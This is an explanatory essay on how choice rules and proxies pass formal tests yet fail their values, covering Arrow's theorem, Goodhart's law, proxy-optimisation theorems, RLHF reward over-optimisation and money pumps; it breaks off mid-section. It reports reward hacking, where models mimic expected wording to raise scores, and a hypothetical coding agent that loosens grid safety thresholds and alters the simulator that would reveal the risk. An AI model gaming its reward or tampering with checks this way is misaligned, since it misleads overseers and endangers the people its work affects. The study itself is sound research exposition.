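# How choice rules can pass their formal tests and still fail the values they serve

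## Choice rules, the values behind them and the tests used to check them

Thirteen people vote yes or no on three proposals, and each proposal fails by seven votes to six. The group has rejected all three, although no one in it voted against all three.

The ballots come from a 1998 paper by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes them. One voter wanted all three proposals, three wanted two (a different pair each), and nine wanted only one, with three voters for each proposal. How bad the result is depends on what the vote was for. If the proposals are unrelated, it is a tolerable compromise, since nine of the thirteen voters got their way on two proposals out of three. If they are three ways of paying for a new school, the school gets no money even though every voter backed at least one of them. Brams and his co-authors saw a conflict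 between two meanings of collective choice, one for single proposals and one for the package.

A choice rule is a procedure that takes preferences, judgments or welfare levels as input and returns a decision or a ranking. Parliaments, committees and developers who train AI systems on many people's opinions all use choice rules. People adopt a rule to serve some value, such as reflecting what the members want, leaving nobody out or dividing a benefit fairly. These values are hard to check directly, so theorists use more definite tests. An axiom is a formal condition, such as "never overrule a unanimous preference", that a rule must meet in every case to pass. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people value, as an exam mark stands in for learning.

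In this field, an axiom is someone's attempt to write down a value, not the self-evident truth that the word suggests. It may demand too little, too much or the wrong thing. Earlier theorists had studied the properties of particular voting procedures. The economist Kenneth Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures have them. He called his conditions "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out. He also accepted that a good rule need not always meet all of them.

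### Voting rules and the conditions on them

Majority rule between two options selects the one that more voters prefer. That description no longer identifies a single procedure when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A.

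| Candidate | First places | One-on-one majority contests won | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 20 |

If each voter names only a favourite, A wins, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the two founders of voting theory in eighteenth-century France, would have elected C, who beats every rival in a one-on-one majority vote. The other founder, Jean-Charles de Borda, would have elected B. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below them and adds up the points from all voters, so the margin of a victory matters as well as who wins. B loses to C by a single vote but beats D by 21 to 0. Theorists still disagree about whether B or C is the better choice.

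Condorcet himself found a gap in his approach. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In this majority cycle, every option loses to another, so there is no majority favourite, even though each voter's ranking is orderly.

Arrow's theory relies mainly on two axioms. The Pareto condition, or unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must not rank the second above the first. Arrow's own version is slightly stronger and requires the rule to rank the first above the second. All 21 voters in the example prefer B to D, so a rule that ranked D above B would violate the condition. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they place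 a third.

Pairwise majority voting meets both conditions, but the Borda count meets only the first. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 6 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

This does not clearly count against Borda. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued that the condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem illustrates his point with the American presidential election of 2000. Under the condition, a rule cannot use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and those opinions were plainly relevant. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook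 chapter on combining people's preferences, offers a weaker condition that the Borda count does meet. If every voter keeps two options in the same order, with the same number of other options between them, the winner must not change from one of the two to the other. In the example above, the first voter puts two more candidates between A and B, so the weaker condition permits the change of winner.

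### Welfare functions

Rankings leave out how much anyone gains or loses. Where numbers for each party's welfare are available, a welfare function combines them into one number. (Arrow instead used "social welfare function" for any procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one.) For example, two parties might face two possible outcomes, (4,4) and (9,1), where the first number is the first party's welfare and the second is the second party's.

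The sum is 8 for (4,4) and 10 for (9,1), so the sum ranks (9,1) higher. The minimum is 4 for (4,4) and 1 for (9,1), and the product is 16 for (4,4) and 9 for (9,1), so both of these rank (4,4) higher. Economists call the product Nash welfare. Some use the geometric mean instead, which is 4 for (4,4) and 3 for (9,1) and always gives the same ranking.

Each formula reflects a different value. The sum reflects classical utilitarianism, which counts only the total. The minimum reflects John Rawls's idea that the position of the worst-off comes first. The product lies between them. It gives more weight to a party that has little, but a large enough gain for another party can still outweigh that party's loss. For example, the product ranks (20,1) above (4,4), because 20 is greater than 16, while the minimum ranks (4,4) higher.

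When all welfare levels are positive, all three formulas meet the Pareto condition, because making everyone better off raises the sum, the minimum and the product. The condition does not rank (4,4) against (9,1), because each party is better off under a different one.

The formulas' results also depend on how welfare is measured. Multiplying the second party's numbers by ten, as a change of unit might, turns the outcomes into (4,40) and (9,10). The sum is now higher for the first outcome, 44 to 19, and the minimum is higher for the second, 9 to 4, so both rankings reverse. The product is still higher for the first, 160 to 90. Adding ten to the second party's original numbers instead, which shifts the zero, gives (4,14) and (9,11). This reverses the rankings by product and minimum, which are now higher for the second outcome, 99 to 56 and 9 to 4, while the sum remains higher for the second,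 20 to 18. Nash welfare, which is the product, therefore needs an agreed zero but not a common unit.

### Arrow's theorem and the dictator

Arrow's theorem shows that, with more than two options, no rule can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting five modest-looking conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a ranking, which may include ties but not cycles. It must satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, it must have no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

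The impossibility can be avoided, but only by giving something up. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if everyone places the options along one common line, such as left to right, and likes them less the further they lie from a personal favourite. This guarantee holds only when opinions have this shape. The Borda count gives up independence. Voters can also grade the options instead of ranking them. A rule that compares median grades meets suitably reworded versions of all five conditions, but it relies on voters meaning roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor". Amartya Sen found that rules that take welfare numbers as input can avoid the impossibility only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's.

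A rule that copies one person's ranking and ignores everyone else's meets four of Arrow's five conditions. It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a ranking. It meets the Pareto condition because if everyone prefers A to B, the dictator does too. It meets independence because its ranking of A and B depends only on how the dictator ranks A and B. The rule defeats the purpose of holding a vote, but only the fifth condition, the ban on dictators, excludes it. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, dictatorships are the only rules that meet the other four conditions.

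Banning dictators still allows rules that come close to dictatorship. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied what happens when the demand for a full ranking is slightly looser, so that A may tie with B and B with C while A still beats C. The rules that remain are oligarchies, in which a group gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can block any decision they oppose. If two people hold this power in an assembly of fifty, the assembly has no dictator in Arrow's sense.

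The ban on dictators can also rule out a democratic procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem gives the example of an imaginary man, Zelig, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, he and his neighbour always form a majority, so the committee's preferences always match his. This formally makes him its dictator, even though he leads nobody and the procedure is as democratic as any.

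The same difficulty arises in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI systems as choice rules that take the preferences of affected groups as part of their input. Anonymity, the requirement that it make no difference who holds which preference, excludes dictators. But a system that ignores everyone also satisfies it, because it treats everyone equally. The paper also notes that the Pareto condition is not about fairness, since an outcome that is ideal for one party and terrible for all the others can satisfy it. Combining tests helps. A system that ignores everyone will sooner or later go against a unanimous preference, so anonymity and the Pareto condition together exclude rules that either would allow on its own. Arrow's theorem limits how many tests can be combined, because past a certain point no rule satisfies them all.

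### Goodhart's law

An AI system's output varies from run to run, and nobody can prove that a large model meets an axiom in every case. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose counting how often a system breaks the axiom on a set of test inputs. This turns a yes-or-no condition into a score that developers can train a system to improve.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar, more general wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

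In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more strictly, as occurring when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M. The regulator permits only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. They distinguish four ways the relationship can then fail.

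Regressional Goodhart can arise from random error alone. If M equals G plus a random error, states with very high scores tend to have both a high G and a positive error. When G and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, a state that scores 10 has an expected true worth of only 5. Every inexact measure has this problem. In this simple model it is fairly harmless, because a higher score still goes with a higher expected worth.

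In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship does not hold. A straight line may fit the data well in the observed range and badly outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

Causal Goodhart arises because the regulator's own action changes the relationship. If someone fills a valley with windmills because wind measurements there were good, the windmills slow the wind. If a teacher coaches pupils in exam technique, their marks rise on two tests, and the mark on one test becomes a worse predictor of the mark on the other.

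Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. The standard example is a story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The harm this does varies widely. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a finding shared by several studies of AI training, some of them on reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score AI outputs. The gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure grows, whatever the optimiser intends. True worth can still rise as the gap widens. In the bell-curve example, it keeps rising while the gap grows from 5 at a score of 10 to 10 at a score of 20. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error. Optimising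 the proxy stays useful when they are more common in the goal. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Many tests fail without a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, where the link between a test and its purpose collapses under pressure. The Pareto condition, for example, was always too weak to secure the purpose of voting, since even a dictatorship can meet it. Benchmarks for AI models, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes them, can fail in both ways. If the test questions leak into the training data, the score stops tracking an ability it used to track, which is a strict Goodhart effect. Even without a leak, a benchmark is a fixed sample of situations, so a high score cannot show how a model will perform when the situations change.

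The two cases require different evidence and different remedies. To establish the strict case, a researcher has to show that the link between the test and the value held under light pressure and broke under heavier pressure. Reducing the pressure may then restore the link. A single counterexample is enough to show that a test is too weak, and fixing it requires adding another condition, since reducing the pressure does not help.

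### Four ways of failing

This report uses the following four categories as a working tool. They do not come from any of the works above, and some cases fit more than one.

A test can be so weak that even dictatorship passes it. Welfare functions show the same problem. The sum, the minimum and the product of people's utilities all meet the Pareto condition, but the sum ranks (9,1) above (4,4), while the other two rank it below. Someone who cares about equal shares therefore learns very little from knowing that a welfare function meets the condition.

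People can also apply a test at the wrong level. In the vote on three proposals, each decision was a proper majority vote between two options, but the combined result was the problem. Similarly, a proof may cover an ideal rule while people use a trained copy of it. The Stanford chapter gives a theorem that links one method of training language models on people's comparisons to the Borda count. It warns that the link may fail in practice, for instance if the people collecting the comparisons include too many long or controversial answers.

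Sometimes the information that matters never enters the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem has a case about a transfer of money from Peter to Paul. In one society Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in another it is the reverse. Either way Paul wants the transfer and Peter does not. A rule that may consider only the pattern of preferences has to treat the two transfers alike, although one gives to the poor and the other takes from them. (Arrow's independence condition does not go this far, but a stronger condition that some theorists have used in its place does.)

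Rankings also don't show which matters are a person's own business. In an example of Sen's, a prudish man would prefer that nobody read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than have his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour's first choice is that the prude read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody" ranks above "the prude" and "the neighbour" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so the Pareto condition ranks "the prude" above "the neighbour", which creates a cycle. A rule that follows every unanimous preference and always produces a ranking must therefore sometimes overrule a person about his own reading.

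Finally, someone can game the test or the rule. In the Borda example with three voters, the one who moved B to last place may have done so just to make A win, without thinking B the worst candidate. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people, and two medieval advocates of the same method recommended that voters first take an oath and cleanse themselves of sin. Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and allows more than two options to win, either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting a preference.

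## A mathematical model of when pursuing a proxy does harm

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some proxies stay useful however hard people pursue them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model in which they could prove when pursuing a proxy does harm. They built it for the case of a designer who cannot write down everything that matters and so gives an AI system a simplified goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the model fits other cases just as well, such as a school that cares about education and measures test scores. He keeps the model but replaces its main condition with two of his own.

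### Features, costs and lower bounds

The model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that affects how good the state is. A feature might be one person's well-being or the amount of beauty in the world. True utility depends on all the features and rises whenever one rises and the others stay the same. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and the rest are "unmentioned" features.

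Resources are finite, so the model rules out states whose cost is too high. The cost function also rises with every feature. Each feature has a lower bound. An optimiser changes the state step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum. The model includes no uncertainty and makes no assumptions about which path the optimiser takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound. If one ended above it, lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending those on a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy, so it was not yet at its maximum. Even a very valuable unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound, because keeping it any higher uses resources that could raise the proxy.

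Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty and the proxy is therefore x alone, maximizing the proxy puts x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of about 4.25.

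Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The proxy's optimum is clearly worse than (3,3), which is worth 6, but slightly better than (2,2), which is worth 4. The table follows one possible route from (3,3). Happiness first grows by using spare resources, and after that it can grow only if beauty decreases.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
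| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

In the last step, the optimiser gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. On a similar route from (2,2), the value reaches 6 at (4,2) and then falls to 4.25, so even an optimiser that ends in a better state than it started in can pass through a much better one on the way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a system that ranks videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. When the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Every other pair of features also eventually lowers true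 utility.

### When the features are people

A feature can represent one person's welfare, in which case the proxy is a welfare function that leaves some people out. In Neth's example, let x be the first person's welfare and y the second's. A rule that maximises x ends at (4.25, 0), which leaves the second person at the lowest possible level. In a larger group, a rule that maximises the total welfare of everyone except one person also leaves that person at the lowest possible level, even if the others wish them no harm.

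With only two people, this rule is a dictatorship in the sense of Arrow's theorem, so it satisfies the Pareto condition. Its final choice is also Pareto efficient, because no feasible state makes one person better off without making the other worse off.

Only the lower bound protects the person left out. If the law guaranteed the second person at least 2, the same rule would stop at (4,2), which is worth 6.

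### Conditions for harm

Driving the features a proxy omits to their minimum is not always bad. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of either feature counts equally toward the limit, but a unit of y adds twice as much true utility, so putting everything into y is the right policy. Any theorem about harm needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

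Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is compactness. For any given level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and stay within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or reduce true utility below that level. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if the value a feature adds per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level, provided that the lower bound of a feature the proxy omits is low enough.

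Neth objects to that proviso. Compactness holds in his example with happiness and beauty, yet an optimiser that starts from (2,2) ends better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem shows that the result would be terrible if the bounds were low, but they may not be. He also objects that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. He converts x + y into a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state and the corner the proxy leads to stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. A condition that excludes this case does not capture what makes proxies harmful.

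His own conditions concern how balanced a good state is:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. If the stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3,3) satisfies Actual Balance. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of 6 at (3,3) but more than the value of 4 at the other starting point.

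These conditions also need less precise measurement than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how the states rank. Rescaling utility can change compactness even if the ranking stays the same.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. He defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. A few more papers of slightly lower significance might be an improvement, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance.

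Actual Balance is the condition that minimising a certain feature would make things worse than they are now. This comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, since the theorem adds only that the optimiser will minimise that feature. Whether the condition holds varies from case to case, and when the features are people, it depends on how one values their welfare. Suppose true value is the product of everyone's welfare and the lower bound is zero. Actual Balance then holds whenever everyone starts above zero, because a single person at zero makes the product zero. If true value is the sum, large enough gains to the others can outweigh that person's loss, so the condition can fail.

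All these results concern the state that the optimiser approaches in the long run. They give no rate, so a school or a developer cannot use them to predict how soon the harm will begin. True utility may rise for a long time, or it may fall from the first step. Neth says that predicting this would take further assumptions about the optimiser's route to that state.

### Objectives that are nearly right

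Neth's version of the model covers proxies that omit something, including a proxy that people value only because it usually accompanies what they want, but not proxies that include every feature and weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, a proxy that rises with every feature can still lead to any state on the frontier, including the one that people value least.

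In Neth's example, a proxy that counts happiness four times as heavily as beauty leads to (4, 2), which is worth 6 when the best possible outcome is worth 6.64. Once a proxy counts happiness at least 19 times as heavily, it leads to (4.25, 0), just as if it had omitted beauty altogether. Including everyone in a welfare function therefore does not protect a person whose weight is small enough.

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be before it is safe. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an agent could be right about all but one and still choose the worst. When the possible states form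 a continuum, a harmful proxy exists however small the permitted error, because the proxy can have a narrow spike in value at the worst point.

These are proofs that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is not a natural function, and they do not estimate how often training would produce such a spike.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy safe. Their answer is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs as fallbacks because it can't reach most of them. In a complex environment this product is enormous. The danger in their model comes from the agent's skill, since an agent that acts at random seldom does anything drastic. They imagine a capable coding agent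 rewarded for minimizing power grid outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the risk.

The main theorem assumes that the designer's opinion of one outcome carries no information about their opinion of any other. A relaxed version lets an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Real reward models generalise from some cases to others, often successfully. The theorem therefore applies to them only to the extent that this generalisation fails for the unusual outcomes that a strong optimiser reaches.

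### Over-optimisation of reward models

Experiments on language models offer something that the theorems lack, a measured curve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic experiment in 2023. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people, and they measured its scores while they optimised against a proxy that had learned from it. The gold score first rose with the square root of the optimised model's distance from the original model, and then it fell. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved.)

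In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of comparison data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond a certain distance, further optimisation cannot help because the data contain no more useful information.

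To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, picked the answer with the highest proxy score from larger and larger samples of these, and recorded the peak gold score. The peak grew with the amount of data roughly as the theory predicts. This growth is slow, since by the formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 40 per cent.

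The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the comparisons were free of noise, and for about 95 or 96 per cent when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against rapid growth than for the exact formula. It also measures the gap between two models, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

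A curve that rises and then falls, like the one in Neth's example, may have a different cause. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, and its errors can come from limited data even when no feature is missing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49 per cent each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a superficial quality gives it the highest score, 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the others.

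A single output in this example has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score from four raises the average to 0.84, mostly by avoiding the mediocre one. Choosing from 50 lowers it to 0.58, and choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.47, because larger samples are more likely to contain the rare bad output. Anyone who tested the proxy only on ordinary outputs would find that it usually ranks them correctly.

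Some imperfect proxies do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every output exactly one point too high but still ranks them all correctly. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true quality can also improve throughout, decline at once, or decline and then recover. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models rarely collapse altogether and more often learn to look good under evaluation. In one case that *Optimizing the Score* takes from Wahi (2026), a changed prompt raised a model's score for the quality of its stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model was mimicking the expected wording and identified defects no more precisely than before.

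### Remedies

One remedy in the original model is to hold every feature the proxy omits at its present level, so that each gain in the proxy is a real gain. From (3,3) in Neth's example, happiness would rise to 3.58 while beauty stayed at 3, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible. But people leave features out of a proxy mainly because they cannot measure them, which also makes those features hard to hold constant.

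Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell more ambitiously propose to keep changing the proxy. They call the extra value a feature provides per unit of resources its sensitivity. At each step, the proxy should contain the most and the least sensitive features, and all other features should stay fixed. If revenue is 8 and community well-being is 2 in their recommendation model, well-being is four times as sensitive, and the system should shift resources towards it until the two are equal. Repeating this leads to the best state, though the proof relies on compactness. The method also requires someone to know the sensitivity of every feature in every state, and Neth replies that anyone who knew that much would hardly need a proxy.

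A less demanding approach is to use several proxies at once. Researchers have trained groups of reward models and required an output to do well on all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which this reduced over-optimisation. Neth accepts that it helps, but several proxies can all miss the same feature.

Neth thinks the most plausible remedy for public policy is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again, an approach he calls "chill optimization". It requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. Marklund and colleagues lend it some support by proving that, even when a designer can communicate very little, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that beats having no information. Their proof does not show where to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate that point in advance,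 because doing so would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak in their experiment because they had the gold model's scores, which developers who serve real people do not have.

Stopping when things get worse has practical problems too. The harm may appear only after a delay. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and stopping would then be a mistake. Stopping an AI system also works only if the system allows people to switch it off.

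Neth considers another reply, that the problem rests on a misunderstanding of decision theory. On this view, nobody has to write down a utility function. A person starts with preferences and makes sure that they satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. (Money-pump arguments are one way of defending these axioms.) Representation theorems show that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they are the preferences of someone who maximises some utility function. Anyone who obeys the axioms therefore already has a utility function and seems not to need a proxy.

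Neth answers that the axioms offer very little guidance, because they guarantee that the agent maximises some utility function but don't restrict which one. Learning that an AI system obeys every axiom should therefore not reassure people about its safety, since a perfectly coherent system could still kill everyone.

By the representation theorems, knowing all of someone's preferences is equivalent, under suitable assumptions, to knowing their utility function. Requiring a system to learn what people prefer as well as obey the axioms, as a defender might propose, is therefore no easier than finding the right utility function. A system that has learned the preferences imperfectly has only another proxy.

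The theorems also hold in reverse. An agent that maximises a proxy is maximising some utility function, so it obeys the axioms. In Neth's example, an agent that cares only about happiness has transitive preferences, and it ranks (4.25, 0) above every other feasible state.

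## Money-pump tests for a single decision maker

Money-pump arguments are the best-known defence of the axioms of decision theory. Each one describes an agent who breaks an axiom and a trader who can use this to take the agent's money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a candidate for a university post and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an assistant professorship at $6,000, and C is an associate professorship at $5,500. The candidate prefers B to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers C to B, and A to C, because each offers more prestige for only slightly less money.

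Suppose she holds A and the dean charges 1 for each swap. She pays 1 to move from A to B, 1 to move from B to C and 1 to move from C back to A. She now has the contract she started with but is 3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Cyclic preferences like these can arise naturally. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes someone who compares options on a hundred aspects and prefers whichever option is better on more of them. This can produce a majority cycle within one person's preferences. With a hundred options, each can be better than the one before it on 99 aspects, while the first is also better than the last on 99.

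### What the test detects

In Gustafsson's version, preferences fail the test if in some possible situation they lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something the agent could have kept for free. The agent must know in advance which offers are coming. Otherwise, the agent might lose only because the trader knew more, which is no sign of irrationality.

Each swap makes sense given the candidate's preferences, so the test concerns the structure of those preferences, not any single choice. The rarity of corrupt deans also makes no difference. Gustafsson holds that people's rationality should not depend on the situations they happen to meet.

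He uses such arguments to defend expected utility theory. An agent who follows this theory assigns a number, a utility, to every possible outcome and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. The theory follows from four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
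- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, adding the same chance of some third result to both does not change this.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Independence is the axiom people most often break without noticing. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a coin flip for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second pair is the first pair with an added one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

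In Gustafsson's pump, this person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of yielding a coin flip for $3 million, and otherwise nothing. A trader asks for a small fee to go away. If the person refuses and the ticket yields the flip, the trader will offer a sure $1 million in its place before the coin lands. The person knows they will accept that offer, so refusing to pay now would leave them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the current ticket. They therefore pay the fee, although they could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

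Gustafsson finds money pumps for the first three axioms, but only something close to one for continuity. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one but would accept no risk of sudden death to get the second. This person will pay a fixed fee to remove even the tiniest risk of death from a gamble. The trader gets the fee for almost nothing, but still has to give something up if the unlikely event occurs, so this is not quite a pump.

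The arguments also build on one another. The argument for transitivity relies on completeness, the argument for the version of independence that the theory needs relies on completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity relies on all three.

### Looking ahead

An obvious reply is that nobody who foresaw the whole scheme would go along with it. Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make up to three offers and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At the last offer she would hold C and have paid 2, and she would accept, because she prefers A to C even after paying 1 more. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A after paying 3. She would refuse it, because she prefers having B after paying 1. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with B after paying 1, which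 she prefers to keeping A. She makes one swap and stops.

Rabinowicz once thought that this settled the matter. In 1997 he found a pump that works on people who look ahead. His trader is persistent, so an offer that the agent refuses comes back at the next of the three stages. The result then depends only on how many swaps the agent makes in total:

| Swaps made | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
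| 1 | B and 1 less |
| 2 | C and 2 less |
| 3 | A and 3 less |

The candidate prefers each result to the one above it. At the last stage she will accept whatever offer is open. At the second stage she knows this, so she expects accepting to lead to one more swap in total than refusing. She prefers the result of one more swap, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first stage. She therefore swaps every time and ends with A and 3 less, even though she foresaw this outcome.

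Backward induction assumes that she would trust her own future rationality even after making choices that the method forbids. If she wouldn't, she might still escape the pump. Gustafsson's "upfront" pump avoids this problem by having the dean ask for the money first. He offers to let the candidate keep A for a fee of 1, and if she pays, the offers end. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for C, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for B. She would accept the last offer because she prefers B to A. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between C and B, and she would take C. At the first, she is choosing between C and A with 1 less, and she pays the fee. She would have kept A for nothing if she had refused all three offers. Since the recommended choice comes first and ends the series, the argument needs no assumption about what she would do after a mistake.

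### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Ned McClennen proposed that a rational agent should choose a plan at the start and then carry it out. Such a "resolute" candidate decides to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump, and does so. The difficulty is that she prefers B to A at the last offer.

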